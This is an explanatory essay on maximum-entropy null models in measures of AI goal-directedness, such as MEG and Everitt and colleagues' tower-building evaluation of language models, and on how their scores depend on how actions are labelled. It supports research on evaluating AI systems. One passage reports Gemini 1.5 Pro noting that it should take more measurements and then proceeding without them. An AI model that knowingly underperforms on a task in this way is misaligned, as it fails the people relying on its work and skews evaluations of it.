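# Maximum entropy behaviour as a null model for an AI system without goals

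## What a null model does and what maximum entropy supplies

A measure of agency is a number for how much a system, such as a trained AI model or a robot, behaves as though it were pursuing a goal. Many concerns about harm from AI involve systems that pursue goals, so researchers would like to detect goal pursuit from behaviour. Several of their measures compare what the system does with what a system choosing at random would do, and report the distance between the two. A large distance counts as evidence of a goal. Anyone judging such a result first has to decide whether random choice was the right comparison.

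The comparison combines a null model, a statistical tool that ecologists have argued over at length, with maximum entropy, a particular idea of randomness from physics and information theory.

### Null models

A null model describes what the data would look like if the effect being tested for were absent. Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads, tosses it 20 times and gets 16 heads. The null model is a fair coin with independent tosses. Such a coin gives 16 or more heads in about 0.6 per cent of 20-toss experiments, so the suspicion looks well founded.

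However, the arithmetic is evidence against the combination of fairness and independence, not against fairness alone. A perfectly balanced coin can produce long runs of heads if the person tosses it lazily, always starting with the previous result face up. The ecologists Colwell and Winkler argued more generally in 1984 that a biogeographer never tests data against randomness as such, only against "patterns generated by a particular model of the world" (quoted in McClain, 2007).

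Ecologists often build null models by shuffling real records, such as which species live on which islands, and checking whether the real pattern differs from the shuffled ones. *Unmasking structural patterns in incidence matrices* notes that the shuffling rule entirely defines the hypothesis under test, because it determines which biological facts survive the shuffle. A pure-chance null keeps almost none of these facts, while the ecological null models in *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management* keep the known features of the system and leave out only the mechanism in question.

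In data mining, for example, two products that each appear in half of all shopping baskets will appear together in a quarter of them even when customers choose the two independently. In *Explicit probabilistic models for databases and networks*, De Bie (2018) therefore wants the null model to include whatever the analyst already knows, such as how popular each product is, so that only departures from that knowledge count as discoveries.

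A small robot turns towards its charging dock at 16 of 20 junctions. As with the coin, the chance of doing at least this well by choosing sides at random is 0.6 per cent. But a robot that drifts to the right because its right wheel is worn would do just as well if the dock lay on that side. A low probability under the null is evidence of an interesting process only when the null already includes the plausible uninteresting sources of variation. *Using null models to infer microbial co-occurrence networks* states this condition for ecological data. When a proposed mechanism explains the data no better than the null, the mechanism may be absent, or the analyst may have modelled it badly or collected too few observations, so a score near zero does not prove that a system has no goal.

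### Entropy and policies

Saying how random something is requires a list of what could happen. The outcome space is that list, a set of mutually exclusive possibilities over which one spreads probabilities. An outcome with probability p has surprise −ln p, which is zero for a certainty and grows without limit as p shrinks. Entropy is the average surprise:

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.8 has an entropy of 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50 nats, and a two-headed coin has zero entropy. The maximum entropy for n outcomes is ln n, which occurs only when all the probabilities are equal.

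The same formula applies to behaviour. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, and the uniform policy gives all available actions the same probability. A robot following the uniform policy has 0.69 nats of entropy at each two-way junction, and one that takes the dock side with probability 0.8 has 0.50. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on gaps of this kind in its score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

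### The maximum entropy principle

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the maximum entropy principle in 1957 as a rule for choosing probabilities when the available information does not determine them. The rule is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known constraints. Jaynes developed it for statistical mechanics, where a physicist may know the average energy of a gas but almost nothing about its individual molecules.

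Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, gives the standard derivation. Let each outcome i have a value εᵢ (its energy, in physics), and require the average value to equal U. The task is to maximise H while the probabilities sum to 1 and Σ pᵢεᵢ = U. Attach a Lagrange multiplier to each condition, α to the sum and β to the average, and set the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero:

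−ln pᵢ − 1 − α − βεᵢ = 0

Solving for pᵢ gives an exponential form:

pᵢ = exp(−βεᵢ) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−βεᵢ) over all outcomes

Entropy is strictly concave, so this solution is the only maximum. Without the constraint on the average, the β term drops out and the distribution is uniform. For a die about which nothing is known, each face has probability 1/6 and the entropy is 1.79 nats. If the average throw has to be 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, each face becomes about 1.45 times as probable as the one below it. The probabilities then rise from 0.054 for a one to 0.347 for a six, and the entropy falls to 1.61 nats.

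If energy is replaced by the expected utility of an action, with the sign reversed so that more is better, the exponential form becomes a Boltzmann policy, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its expected utility. The multiplier β is the rationality parameter, which sets how sharply the policy favours better actions. At β = 0 the policy is uniform. The maximum entropy principle can therefore supply both of the models that an agency score compares, one of a goal-seeking system and one of a system without goals.

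Plain maximum entropy makes a choice by weighting all outcomes equally. If the outcomes are the eleven possible totals of two dice, each gets a probability of 1/11, or 9 per cent. But a total of 2 is much rarer than that, since only one of the 36 possible pairs produces it. We can correct for this by maximising entropy relative to a base measure, a weighting m of the outcomes. The quantity to maximise becomes −Σ p ln(p/m), and without constraints the answer is m itself. Korbel shows that such weights arise in physics from the number of sublevels within each energy level. If we had listed the 36 pairs as the outcomes, plain maximum entropy would have given a total of 2 a probability of 1/36 without a base measure. This is an example of representation dependence, which means that the same information gives different answers when the outcome space is described differently.

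The usual rule for revising probabilities is conditionalization, which sets the new probability of a claim to its old probability given what one has learned. If one learns that a fair die shows an even number, the probabilities of two, four and six each rise from 1/6 to 1/3. Maximum entropy and conditionalization can give different probabilities, as Grünwald and Dawid (2004) warn in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*.

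### The case for the principle

Jaynes argued that the maximum entropy distribution adds nothing to what is known. Shore and Johnson (1978), in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, quote his objection that anyone who picks a different distribution is inventing information that the problem did not supply. This argument is appealing for a null model, which should not add structure of its own. But it depends on entropy being the right measure of how much a distribution assumes. Shore and Johnson thought the argument made the principle plausible but did not prove it, since someone could still ask why we should maximise entropy and not some other function.

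Their answer, which reached a journal in 1980, was to leave measures of information aside and write down what any sensible method of inference should satisfy. Informally, they had four axioms:

- The method gives a single answer.
- The answer does not depend on the coordinates in which one states the problem.
- Independent information about independent systems leads to the same result whether one handles the systems separately or together.
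- The same holds for information about separate subsets of a system's states.

From these they derived that, when information comes as constraints on averages, maximising any function other than entropy leads to inconsistency, unless that function has its maxima in the same places.

Korbel recounts how Jos Uffink showed that Shore and Johnson's axioms permit a whole family of functions, of which entropy is only one. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, trace the gap in the proof to Shore and Johnson's assumption that if the constraints on two systems are independent, the joint distribution must be the product of the separate ones. But having no information about an interaction is different from knowing that there is none. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) concludes that the resulting distribution is no longer maximally noncommittal,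 because it includes an independence that was not in the given information.

For agency scores, this dispute affects the Boltzmann policy but not the uniform policy. Every function in Uffink's family yields the uniform distribution when there are no constraints. Under a constraint on an average, however, other members of the family give curves that are not exponential, so the Boltzmann policy needs the extra assumption about independence or some separate defence.

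Without constraints, maximum entropy gives a uniform distribution because it starts from one. Shore and Johnson obtain maximum entropy as the uniform-prior case of a more general rule, which changes a prior distribution as little as possible to meet the constraints. Jizba and Korbel state the assumption explicitly as a fifth axiom: in the absence of any information, the answer should be uniform. The axioms guide how to move away from the uniform distribution when a constraint is added, but they offer little support for starting there. This matters for an unconstrained null model because its answer is the starting distribution.

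Grünwald and Dawid make a different kind of argument, about prediction. Under log loss, a forecaster who gave probability q to the outcome that occurred has a loss of −ln q. Someone who forecasts 0.5 for heads has a loss of 0.69 nats per toss however the coin lands. Someone who forecasts 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50 if the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and 1.33 if it lands heads 20 per cent of the time. The uniform forecast of 0.5 has the smallest worst-case average loss.

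The result extends to constraints on an average. In the exponential form, ln p is a constant minus β times the value of the outcome, so the expected loss depends only on the average value, which is the same for all the permitted distributions. For the die with mean 4.5, the expected loss is 1.61 nats under each of these distributions. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss if the die follows the maximum entropy distribution, because expected log loss is lowest only when the forecast matches the true distribution.

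Grünwald and Dawid decline to treat this as a vindication, and note that guarding against the worst case has problems of its own. There is a more specific problem for agency, because with no constraints the worst case ranges over every possible policy, including those of systems that skilfully pursue goals. The guarantee makes the uniform policy a safe prediction when we know nothing about a system, which is different from knowing that it has no goals.

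### Three things the claim can mean

"Maximum entropy is the right null for a system without goals" can be a claim about belief, a claim about behaviour, or a convention.

As a claim about belief, the maximum entropy null model means that an observer who knows only that a system has no goals should expect each available action with equal probability. The arguments from Jaynes, the axioms and worst-case loss are all relevant to this reading. Anyone defending it has to show that "has no goals" carries no further information about what the system will do, since any such information would enter as a constraint and could make the distribution non-uniform. They also have to justify the list of actions and the weight given to each.

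As a claim about behaviour, the maximum entropy null model means that systems without goals actually behave with maximum entropy. No argument about what to believe in ignorance can establish that. If an observer knows that a coin is bent, but not which way, 0.5 is a reasonable degree of belief in heads for a single toss. But the coin does not land heads half the time, and a fair coin is a bad null model for a series of tosses. If the bent coin lands on its favoured side 80 per cent of the time, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least 16 times in 20 tosses. A fair coin has about a 1.2 per cent chance of a split at least that lopsided, in either direction.

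Physics does have a counting argument about behaviour. Korbel gives the example of five throws of a die that average 3.8. The faces 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can come up in 120 orders, but four 4s and one 3 can come up in only five, so if all orders are equally likely, the varied result is 24 times as probable. The advantage of high-entropy results grows exponentially with the number of throws. The argument assumes that all detailed histories are equally likely, and whether they are depends on the mechanism.

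Another of Korbel's cases, the sample-space reducing process, shows how easily the premise fails. A ball bounces down a staircase of ten steps, landing each time on any of the lower steps with equal probability. When it reaches the bottom, someone puts it back on a random step. Nothing here has a goal, and every bounce is as random as the staircase allows. Yet the ball makes 34 per cent of its landings on the bottom step and 3 per cent on the top one, where a uniform null would predict 10 per cent for each. Defending the claim about behaviour therefore requires evidence about how real systems work.

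Finally, the uniform policy can serve as a convention, an agreed zero like sea level for altitude. Using it this way doesn't require believing that systems without goals score zero. It is practical because the zero is easy to compute, and two laboratories that use the same list of actions will agree on where it lies. But until someone finds out what scores systems without goals get, a positive score only measures how far a system's behaviour is from uniform.

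Published definitions tend to mix these readings. MacDermott and colleagues subtract the uniform policy's accuracy to measure predictive accuracy relative to random chance, which also keeps MEG from going negative. Those reasons are enough to justify the subtraction as a convention. They also interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one, which is accurate as long as pure randomness is the only alternative considered. Taking the same number as evidence for a goal over no goal relies on the claim about behaviour, or at least the claim about belief.

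## How agency measures score a system against a random policy

MEG relies more heavily on maximum entropy than the other agency measures that use a random policy. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a thing when doing so helps us predict what it will do, an approach he called the intentional stance. For example, someone who assumes that a chess program is trying to win will predict its moves better than someone who tries to work them out from its circuits. MacDermott and colleagues, who presented MEG at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, turned this idea into a definition. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that one can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it optimises that function. A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher the better the outcome serves the supposed goal.

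### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues use the running example of a mouse in the middle of a small grid, where cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves towards it or away from it. They describe this with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The cheese's position affects the mouse's move, and both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese. The hypothesised utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

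Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which gives it an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Judging whether the goal explains this behaviour takes a forecast of what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. A forecast of perfect behaviour would be too strict, because it would give zero probability to the mistakes that a real cheese-seeker makes. MEG therefore covers every level of competence. For each expected utility that some policy can attain (in this case anything from −1 to +1), it includes the policy with the highest entropy among those that attain it. These policies form the maximum entropy policy set, and MEG is the accuracy of the best forecaster in the set minus the accuracy of the uniform policy:

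MEG = max E[ Σ ( ln π\*(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the action taken, s is what the system can observe and n is the number of available actions. The average E is over what the system actually does, and the maximum is over the policies π\* in the set.

For a single decision, the set consists of Boltzmann policies, one for each value of β. A Boltzmann mouse goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). This matches the real mouse's 0.8 when e^2β = 4, so the best fit is β = ln 2. The average log-probability of the real mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 under this policy and ln ½ = −0.69 under the uniform policy. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always goes towards the cheese, the best-fit β is infinite, the average log-probability is 0 and the score is 0.69 nats.

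These scores add up over decisions, so the robot that turned towards its charging dock at 16 of 20 junctions would score 20 × 0.193 = 3.9 nats. Its record is therefore about 47 times as probable under the fitted Boltzmann policy as under the uniform one, although fitting β to the same record biases the comparison somewhat towards the Boltzmann policy.

The best β is easy to find in principle because forecasting accuracy is a concave function of β, with a single peak. The slope of that function is the real system's expected utility minus the Boltzmann policy's, so the peak is where the two are equal. An algorithm can start from any β, raising it while the real system has the higher expected utility and lowering it while the Boltzmann policy does.

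When a system makes a series of decisions, the benefit of an action may come only later. MacDermott and colleagues account for this in Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They use soft value iteration, a method Brian Ziebart developed for inferring goals from behaviour. It works backwards from the last step and values each action at its immediate utility plus the expected value of (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ), where Q is the value of each action available at the next step. For large positive β, the log term is close to the value of the best next action. The policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ). Computing MEG this way requires being able to try out policies in the system's environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough.

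### Maximum entropy on both sides of the comparison

Maximum entropy supplies both MEG's null model, the uniform policy, and its model of goal pursuit, the Boltzmann policy. This makes it possible to rewrite the score. As with the die whose average throw was fixed, the exponential form means that the average log-probability of the system's behaviour depends only on the expected utility that the system achieves. At the best β the Boltzmann policy achieves the same expected utility, so the average is also the same as it would be for the Boltzmann policy's own behaviour, which is minus that policy's entropy. For one decision with n options,

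MEG = ln n − H(fitted Boltzmann policy)

For the mouse this is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 again. A similar cancellation works over many steps in a Markov decision process.

For a given utility function and environment, MEG depends only on a system's expected utility, so two systems with the same expected utility get the same score even if they behave differently. The score rises at a rate of β per unit of expected utility, so above the uniform policy's level, better performance always means a higher score.

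A system can depart from random behaviour without raising its MEG score. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, is not random at all. But it gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would, so the best-fitting β and the score are both 0. The robot that drifts to the right because of a worn wheel, however, gets a positive score if its dock happens to lie on the right. If it turns right 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.19 nats per junction, the same as a robot that seeks the dock and turns towards it equally often.

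### Properties of the score

MEG lies between zero and the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision, so longer problems with more options allow higher scores. The uniform policy scores zero. A system reaches the maximum if it follows the only optimal policy for the utility function. If several policies are equally good, following one of them scores lower because a random choice is more likely to pick an optimal policy.

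The original proof that the score has a lower bound of zero was wrong. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the average log-probability in the formula has no lower limit, because a forecast can give a tiny probability to what happens. One of the paper's authors agreed, kept the claim and corrected the proof. The uniform policy is in the maximum entropy set, because it is the highest-entropy policy that attains its own expected utility. The best forecaster in the set therefore predicts at least as well as the uniform policy, so the difference between them cannot be negative. As a result, even aimless behaviour can only fail to support the hypothesis of a goal, not count against it.

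Multiplying a utility function by any number other than zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. This is an advantage over fixing β at 1, as some applications of Ziebart's framework in effect do. With β = 1, the always-correct mouse's moves have an average log-probability of −0.13 if the cheese is worth ±1 and −0.018 if it is worth ±2, so the mouse would look more goal-directed only because the units changed. In MEG, doubling the utilities halves the best β, so the maximum entropy policy stays the same.

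The multiplier can also be negative, so a system that works against a utility function scores as highly as one that works for it. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time has a best β of −ln 2 and a score of 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because MEG measures how unlikely a level of performance is to be an accident, and consistent failure can be as unlikely as consistent success. Their signed version multiplies the score by −1 when the system does worse than the uniform policy. Anyone using the unsigned score should check the direction before concluding that a system wants what the utility function rewards.

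Finally, a system scores zero for any utility function whose value it cannot affect. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the maximum entropy set contains only the uniform policy. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) question this property in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, using the example of a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Wandering at random is as good a way for the mouse to get cheese as any other. They argue that since zero is also the highest score available, every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. They make a similar point about a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves.

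The objection is weak on MEG's own scale. MEG measures an amount of evidence, so a score of zero is correct when watching the mouse gives no evidence about whether it is pursuing cheese. But the objection matters for anyone who divides MEG by its highest attainable value to get a score between 0 and 1. Without cheese, both values are zero, so the rescaled score is undefined.

### When the goal is unknown

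An analyst may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing which. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown way. MEG is then the highest score for any utility function in a given class. If the mouse's utility can depend only on whether it gets the cheese, there are in effect three utility functions to try: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it, and indifference.

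The score depends heavily on the class of utility functions considered. The mouse that always goes left scores zero for every utility function about cheese, but it scores the maximum of 0.69 if the class includes a preference for ending up on the left. If utility functions can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. The researchers therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very insightful.

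"Measuring Goal-Directedness" proves that if a system can affect a distant target only through certain intermediate variables, its score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the target. A system that is goal-directed towards the state of the world next week must therefore also be goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow, so an analyst does not have to look far ahead to find evidence of goal-directedness.

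### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its move would have taken it. The goal square gives a reward of +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. They computed MEG for this known reward and also for the best utility function that a small neural network could represent.

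In one experiment they degraded an optimal policy by making the agent choose at random with probability ε at each step. The scores in nats were as follows, with the unknown-utility figures averaged over several runs:

| ε | MEG for the known reward | MEG for an unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
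| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random. The known-reward score rises slightly at ε = 0.9, possibly because that policy does slightly worse than a uniform one. The score is unsigned, so doing worse than uniform also raises it.

At ε = 0.1 the agent still takes the best action more than nine times in ten, yet its score for the known reward is only 2.4. An optimal policy for the same one-square goal scored 37.8 in the other experiment. The cliff probably explains the low score. An agent that slips at random beside a cliff loses a lot of reward, whereas a Boltzmann policy makes most of its mistakes where they lose little. To lose as much reward as the slipping agent, a Boltzmann policy has to behave far more randomly overall, so the fitted β is low. The score for an unknown utility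 function falls less because the neural network can find a utility function under which such slips lose less utility. A low score for a known goal can therefore mean that the Boltzmann policy is a bad model of how the system makes mistakes.

The other experiment varied the difficulty of the task. The researchers extended the goal region to between one and four squares along the top row and the back column, and scored an optimal policy for each version. For the known reward, the scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. Although the last score rose slightly, the researchers interpret the overall fall as a sign that success is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies succeed. The AI alignment researcher Adam Shimi had earlier used a uniformly random policy to measure how trivial a goal is. The sooner the random policy is likely to reach the goal, the more trivial the goal is. Shimi subtracted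 this triviality from a system's success at reaching the goal, so that a system would get little credit for reaching a goal that random behaviour is likely to reach quickly.

With an unknown utility function, the scores were 34.3, 32.1, 33.6 and 35.4. They stayed high because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it were pursuing a narrower and harder goal. For the one-square region, the unknown-utility score was lower than the known-utility score, although a maximum over a class that includes the true reward should be at least as high. Training a neural network may not find the best utility function, so in practice the unknown-utility method gives only a lower bound.

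In these experiments, MEG responded as intended when uniform noise diluted a goal-seeking policy. However, the experiments did not include a system that behaves regularly without having a goal, such as the ball on the staircase. They therefore support MEG as a measure of how random a system's pursuit of a goal is, but do not show how well it distinguishes systems with goals from systems without them.

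### Performance relative to capability

Because MEG for a known goal depends only on expected utility, it cannot distinguish motivation from skill. Suppose a mouse always goes where it smells cheese, but its nose is right only 80 per cent of the time. The mouse scores 0.69 if the analyst's model includes the smell, because it then follows the only optimal policy. It scores 0.19 if the model includes only the true position of the cheese, the same as a mouse that has a perfect nose but sometimes ignores it.

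Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove this confusion. Tom Everitt is also one of the researchers behind MEG. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀)

R is the system's average return, where return is the total reward collected in a task. R₀ is the average return of a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random, and R\* is the best average return possible with the system's actual capabilities. A score of 0 means the system did no better than random, and 1 means it made full use of its capabilities. A negative score means it did worse than random, while a score above 1 suggests that the researchers underestimated what it could do. The formula has no entropy term, but the uniform policy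 again scores 0.

The tasks take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. To estimate R\*, the researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task. In each simulation, they added errors from that record to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and recorded their true heights.

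The same simulation supplies R₀ by picking two blocks at random and stacking them. In the other tasks, which involve splitting the blocks into two towers of similar height, it picks one of the possible arrangements at random. This differs from the uniform policy in the definition, under which a language model would choose its words uniformly at random and produce gibberish instead of a tower.

The choice of random baseline greatly affects the score. With four blocks, two random ones have an average combined height of 15 cm and the two tallest an average of 17 cm. Suppose a model could reach 16.8 cm with its measuring ability but averages only 16.2 cm. Its score is 1.2/1.8 = 0.67 against two random blocks, but would be 16.2/16.8 = 0.96 against random text, which gives a tower height of zero. The random-blocks baseline is more informative because it tests only whether the model chose the blocks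 well, assuming it understood the task. Null models in ecology are similar in this respect. A reader who knew only the formal definition would misunderstand a score of zero, which here means that the model did no better than stacking two random blocks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most did not fully use their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and seemed to fall somewhat short only in tasks that required measuring. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking any.

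The ranking of the models was roughly the same in all four main tasks, and broadly similar when the researchers measured how persistently a model rebuilt a fallen tower. It differed from the ranking by performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o carried out a building plan almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan, so their scores were lower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

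These results are evidence that the measure captures something other than skill, at least for models of that period. The main weakness is the estimate of R\*, which assumes that models try their hardest on the small subtasks. A model that was equally careless in both settings would have a low R\* and a misleadingly high score. The researchers also excluded runs that went over a step limit, usually around 100, which they report was rare except in the smaller models.

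Some later work drops the random baseline. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids towards a goal square, and compared its moves only with an optimal policy. The model chose an optimal move every time in open grids and 66.6 per cent of the time in the most maze-like ones. These figures are hard to compare without a null model. In a maze with no loops, only one of the four moves is optimal, so a uniform policy would be right 25 per cent of the time. In an open grid, two of the four are usually optimal, so it would be right about half the time. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfection is 1, the maze result is 0.55.

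Arghal and colleagues address the problem of capability by examining the model's internal activity. They trained a small network on this activity to reconstruct where the model represented itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal in the reconstructed one. Many of the mistakes could therefore come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. A score based on behaviour alone would not show this.

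### Sampling whole policies

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) use as their null model a policy drawn uniformly at random from all possible deterministic policies, rather than a policy that acts at random. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ such policies, or about a million. Under this null, a system without a goal can therefore behave quite regularly, like a mouse that always goes left.

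The alternative is to draw a reward function at random, with each reward uniform between −1 and 1, and then take a policy that is optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probabilities under the two procedures:

G = P(policy | random rewards) / P(policy | uniform choice of policy)

A ratio of G = 1 is neutral, and a high ratio means that the policy is optimal for unusually many reward functions. The mouse has four fixed policies, each with a probability of 1/4 under a uniform draw: go to the cheese, avoid it, always go left and always go right. If the reward depends only on whether the mouse has the cheese, half of all reward functions favour getting it and half favour missing it. Seeking and avoiding the cheese then each have G = (1/2)/(1/4) = 2, while always going left or right has G = 0. But if each of the four combinations of cheese position and move has its own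 independent reward, every policy is optimal for a quarter of the reward functions, so all four have G = 1.

Larger problems have too many reward functions to go through, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They generate equal numbers of policies by the two procedures and train the classifier to tell them apart. If it gives a probability p that a policy came from random rewards, Bayes' theorem gives G = p/(1 − p), so a p of 0.9 means G = 9.

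They tried this on 10,000 randomly generated decision problems with ten states and four actions, solving half of them for random rewards and assigning random policies to the rest. The classifier's most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies rated as goal-directed tended to avoid staying put and to pass through more states, which fits earlier theoretical work on how optimal policies keep their options open. This is some evidence that the ratio detects planning over several steps, although the problems were tiny and the researchers chose the features by hand.

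In their experiments with the language model LLaMA-2-7B, the researchers trained some versions of the model on feedback about only one or ten tokens (the chunks of text it processes) in each passage, and others on feedback about every token. They did not use a random policy. A classifier could distinguish the versions by their internal activity, even on a different set of mathematics problems. The sparse feedback is meant to represent a more distant goal, but the researchers present this as a loose analogy with their mathematical definition. The experiments show that one can detect a difference in training, without showing that one can detect a goal.

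Xu and Rivera call uniform sampling a very poor baseline for highly coherent policies, the ones that matter most, because a classifier may tell them from random policies too easily. Its probabilities would then cluster near 0 or 1, where small errors greatly change G. For example, a p of 0.999 gives G = 999, while a p of 0.9999 gives G = 9,999. They suggest splitting the comparison into stages, first comparing policies for sparse rewards with policies for ordinary random rewards, and then comparing policies for ordinary random rewards with uniformly drawn ones. Multiplying the two ratios gives the ratio of a policy's probability under sparse rewards to its probability under a uniform draw. The uniform draw is therefore still the null model, and the stages only make the estimate more stable.

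## How the score depends on the list of possible actions and outcomes

The uniform policy's predictions depend on how we divide the system's behaviour into actions. This problem, called representation dependence, affects maximum entropy in general. Halpern and Koller give an example in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*. Suppose we have no information about whether an object is colourful. If "colourful" is the only property we can describe, there are two possibilities, and maximum entropy gives each a probability of 1/2. If we instead describe objects by three yes-or-no properties, red, blue and green, there are eight combinations. The object is colourful in seven of them, so the probability is 7/8. If we list red, blue, green and colourless as four exclusive possibilities, it is 3/4, even though we know no more about the object than before.

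The problem remains when we have some information. Suppose we learn that half of all birds fly. The properties "bird" and "flies" give four combinations. Assigning each a probability of 1/4 fits the information and makes the probability that something is a bird 1/2. The properties "bird" and "flying bird" give only three possible combinations, because a flying bird has to be a bird. Assigning each a probability of 1/3 also fits the information, but makes the probability that something is a bird 2/3. The answer changes because the second pair of properties does not divide non-birds into those that fly and those that don't.

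### The relabelled mouse

A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has a MEG score of 0.19 nats if the analyst records two moves, "towards" and "away". If the analyst instead records walking and running towards the cheese as separate moves, and the mouse does each equally often, the uniform policy gives each of the three moves probability 1/3 and so goes towards the cheese two times in three. The best-fitting Boltzmann policy still goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, split equally between walking and running because they have the same utility. The average log-probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −1.05, against −1.10 for the uniform policy, so the score falls to 0.04. If the analyst separates walking and running only for going away, the score rises to 0.46.

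There is a general rule behind these numbers. Let p be the probability that the mouse goes towards the cheese. Suppose that a labels count as "towards" and b labels count as "away", and that utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese. The fitted Boltzmann policy gives each "towards" label a probability of p/a and each "away" label (1 − p)/b, so the average log-probability of the mouse's moves is

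p ln(p/a) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/b)

For the uniform policy it is −ln(a + b). Write q for the share of labels that count as "towards", a/(a + b). Subtracting gives

MEG = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when p equals q. The score depends on the number of labels but not on how often the mouse uses each gait, so a mouse that always runs gets the same score as one that alternates. The scores below are for mice that go towards the cheese 50, 80 and 100 per cent of the time.

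| "Towards" labels | "Away" labels | q | Score at 50% | Score at 80% | Score at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |

A mouse that tosses a coin to choose its direction scores 0 when each direction has one label, as it should. With two labels for "towards" and one for "away", it scores 0.06, which is more than a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores with the same labels. The signed version of MEG would give the coin-tossing mouse −0.06, as though it were avoiding the cheese. With four labels for "towards" and one for "away", it gets the same unsigned score as a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

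Splitting "towards" and "away" into two gaits each does not change the scores, because q is still 1/2. However, the upper bound on MEG is ln n, where n is the number of labels, so it rises from 0.69 to 1.39 when two labels become four. Dividing by this bound to get a score between 0 and 1 would therefore lower the 80 per cent mouse's score from 0.28 to 0.14.

The effect grows with the length of the record. The record of the robot that turned towards its dock at 16 of 20 junctions was about 47 times as probable under the fitted Boltzmann policy as under the uniform one. This ratio falls to 2.4 if there are two labels for turning towards the dock and one for turning away, and rises to about 9,800 if there is one label for turning towards it and two for turning away.

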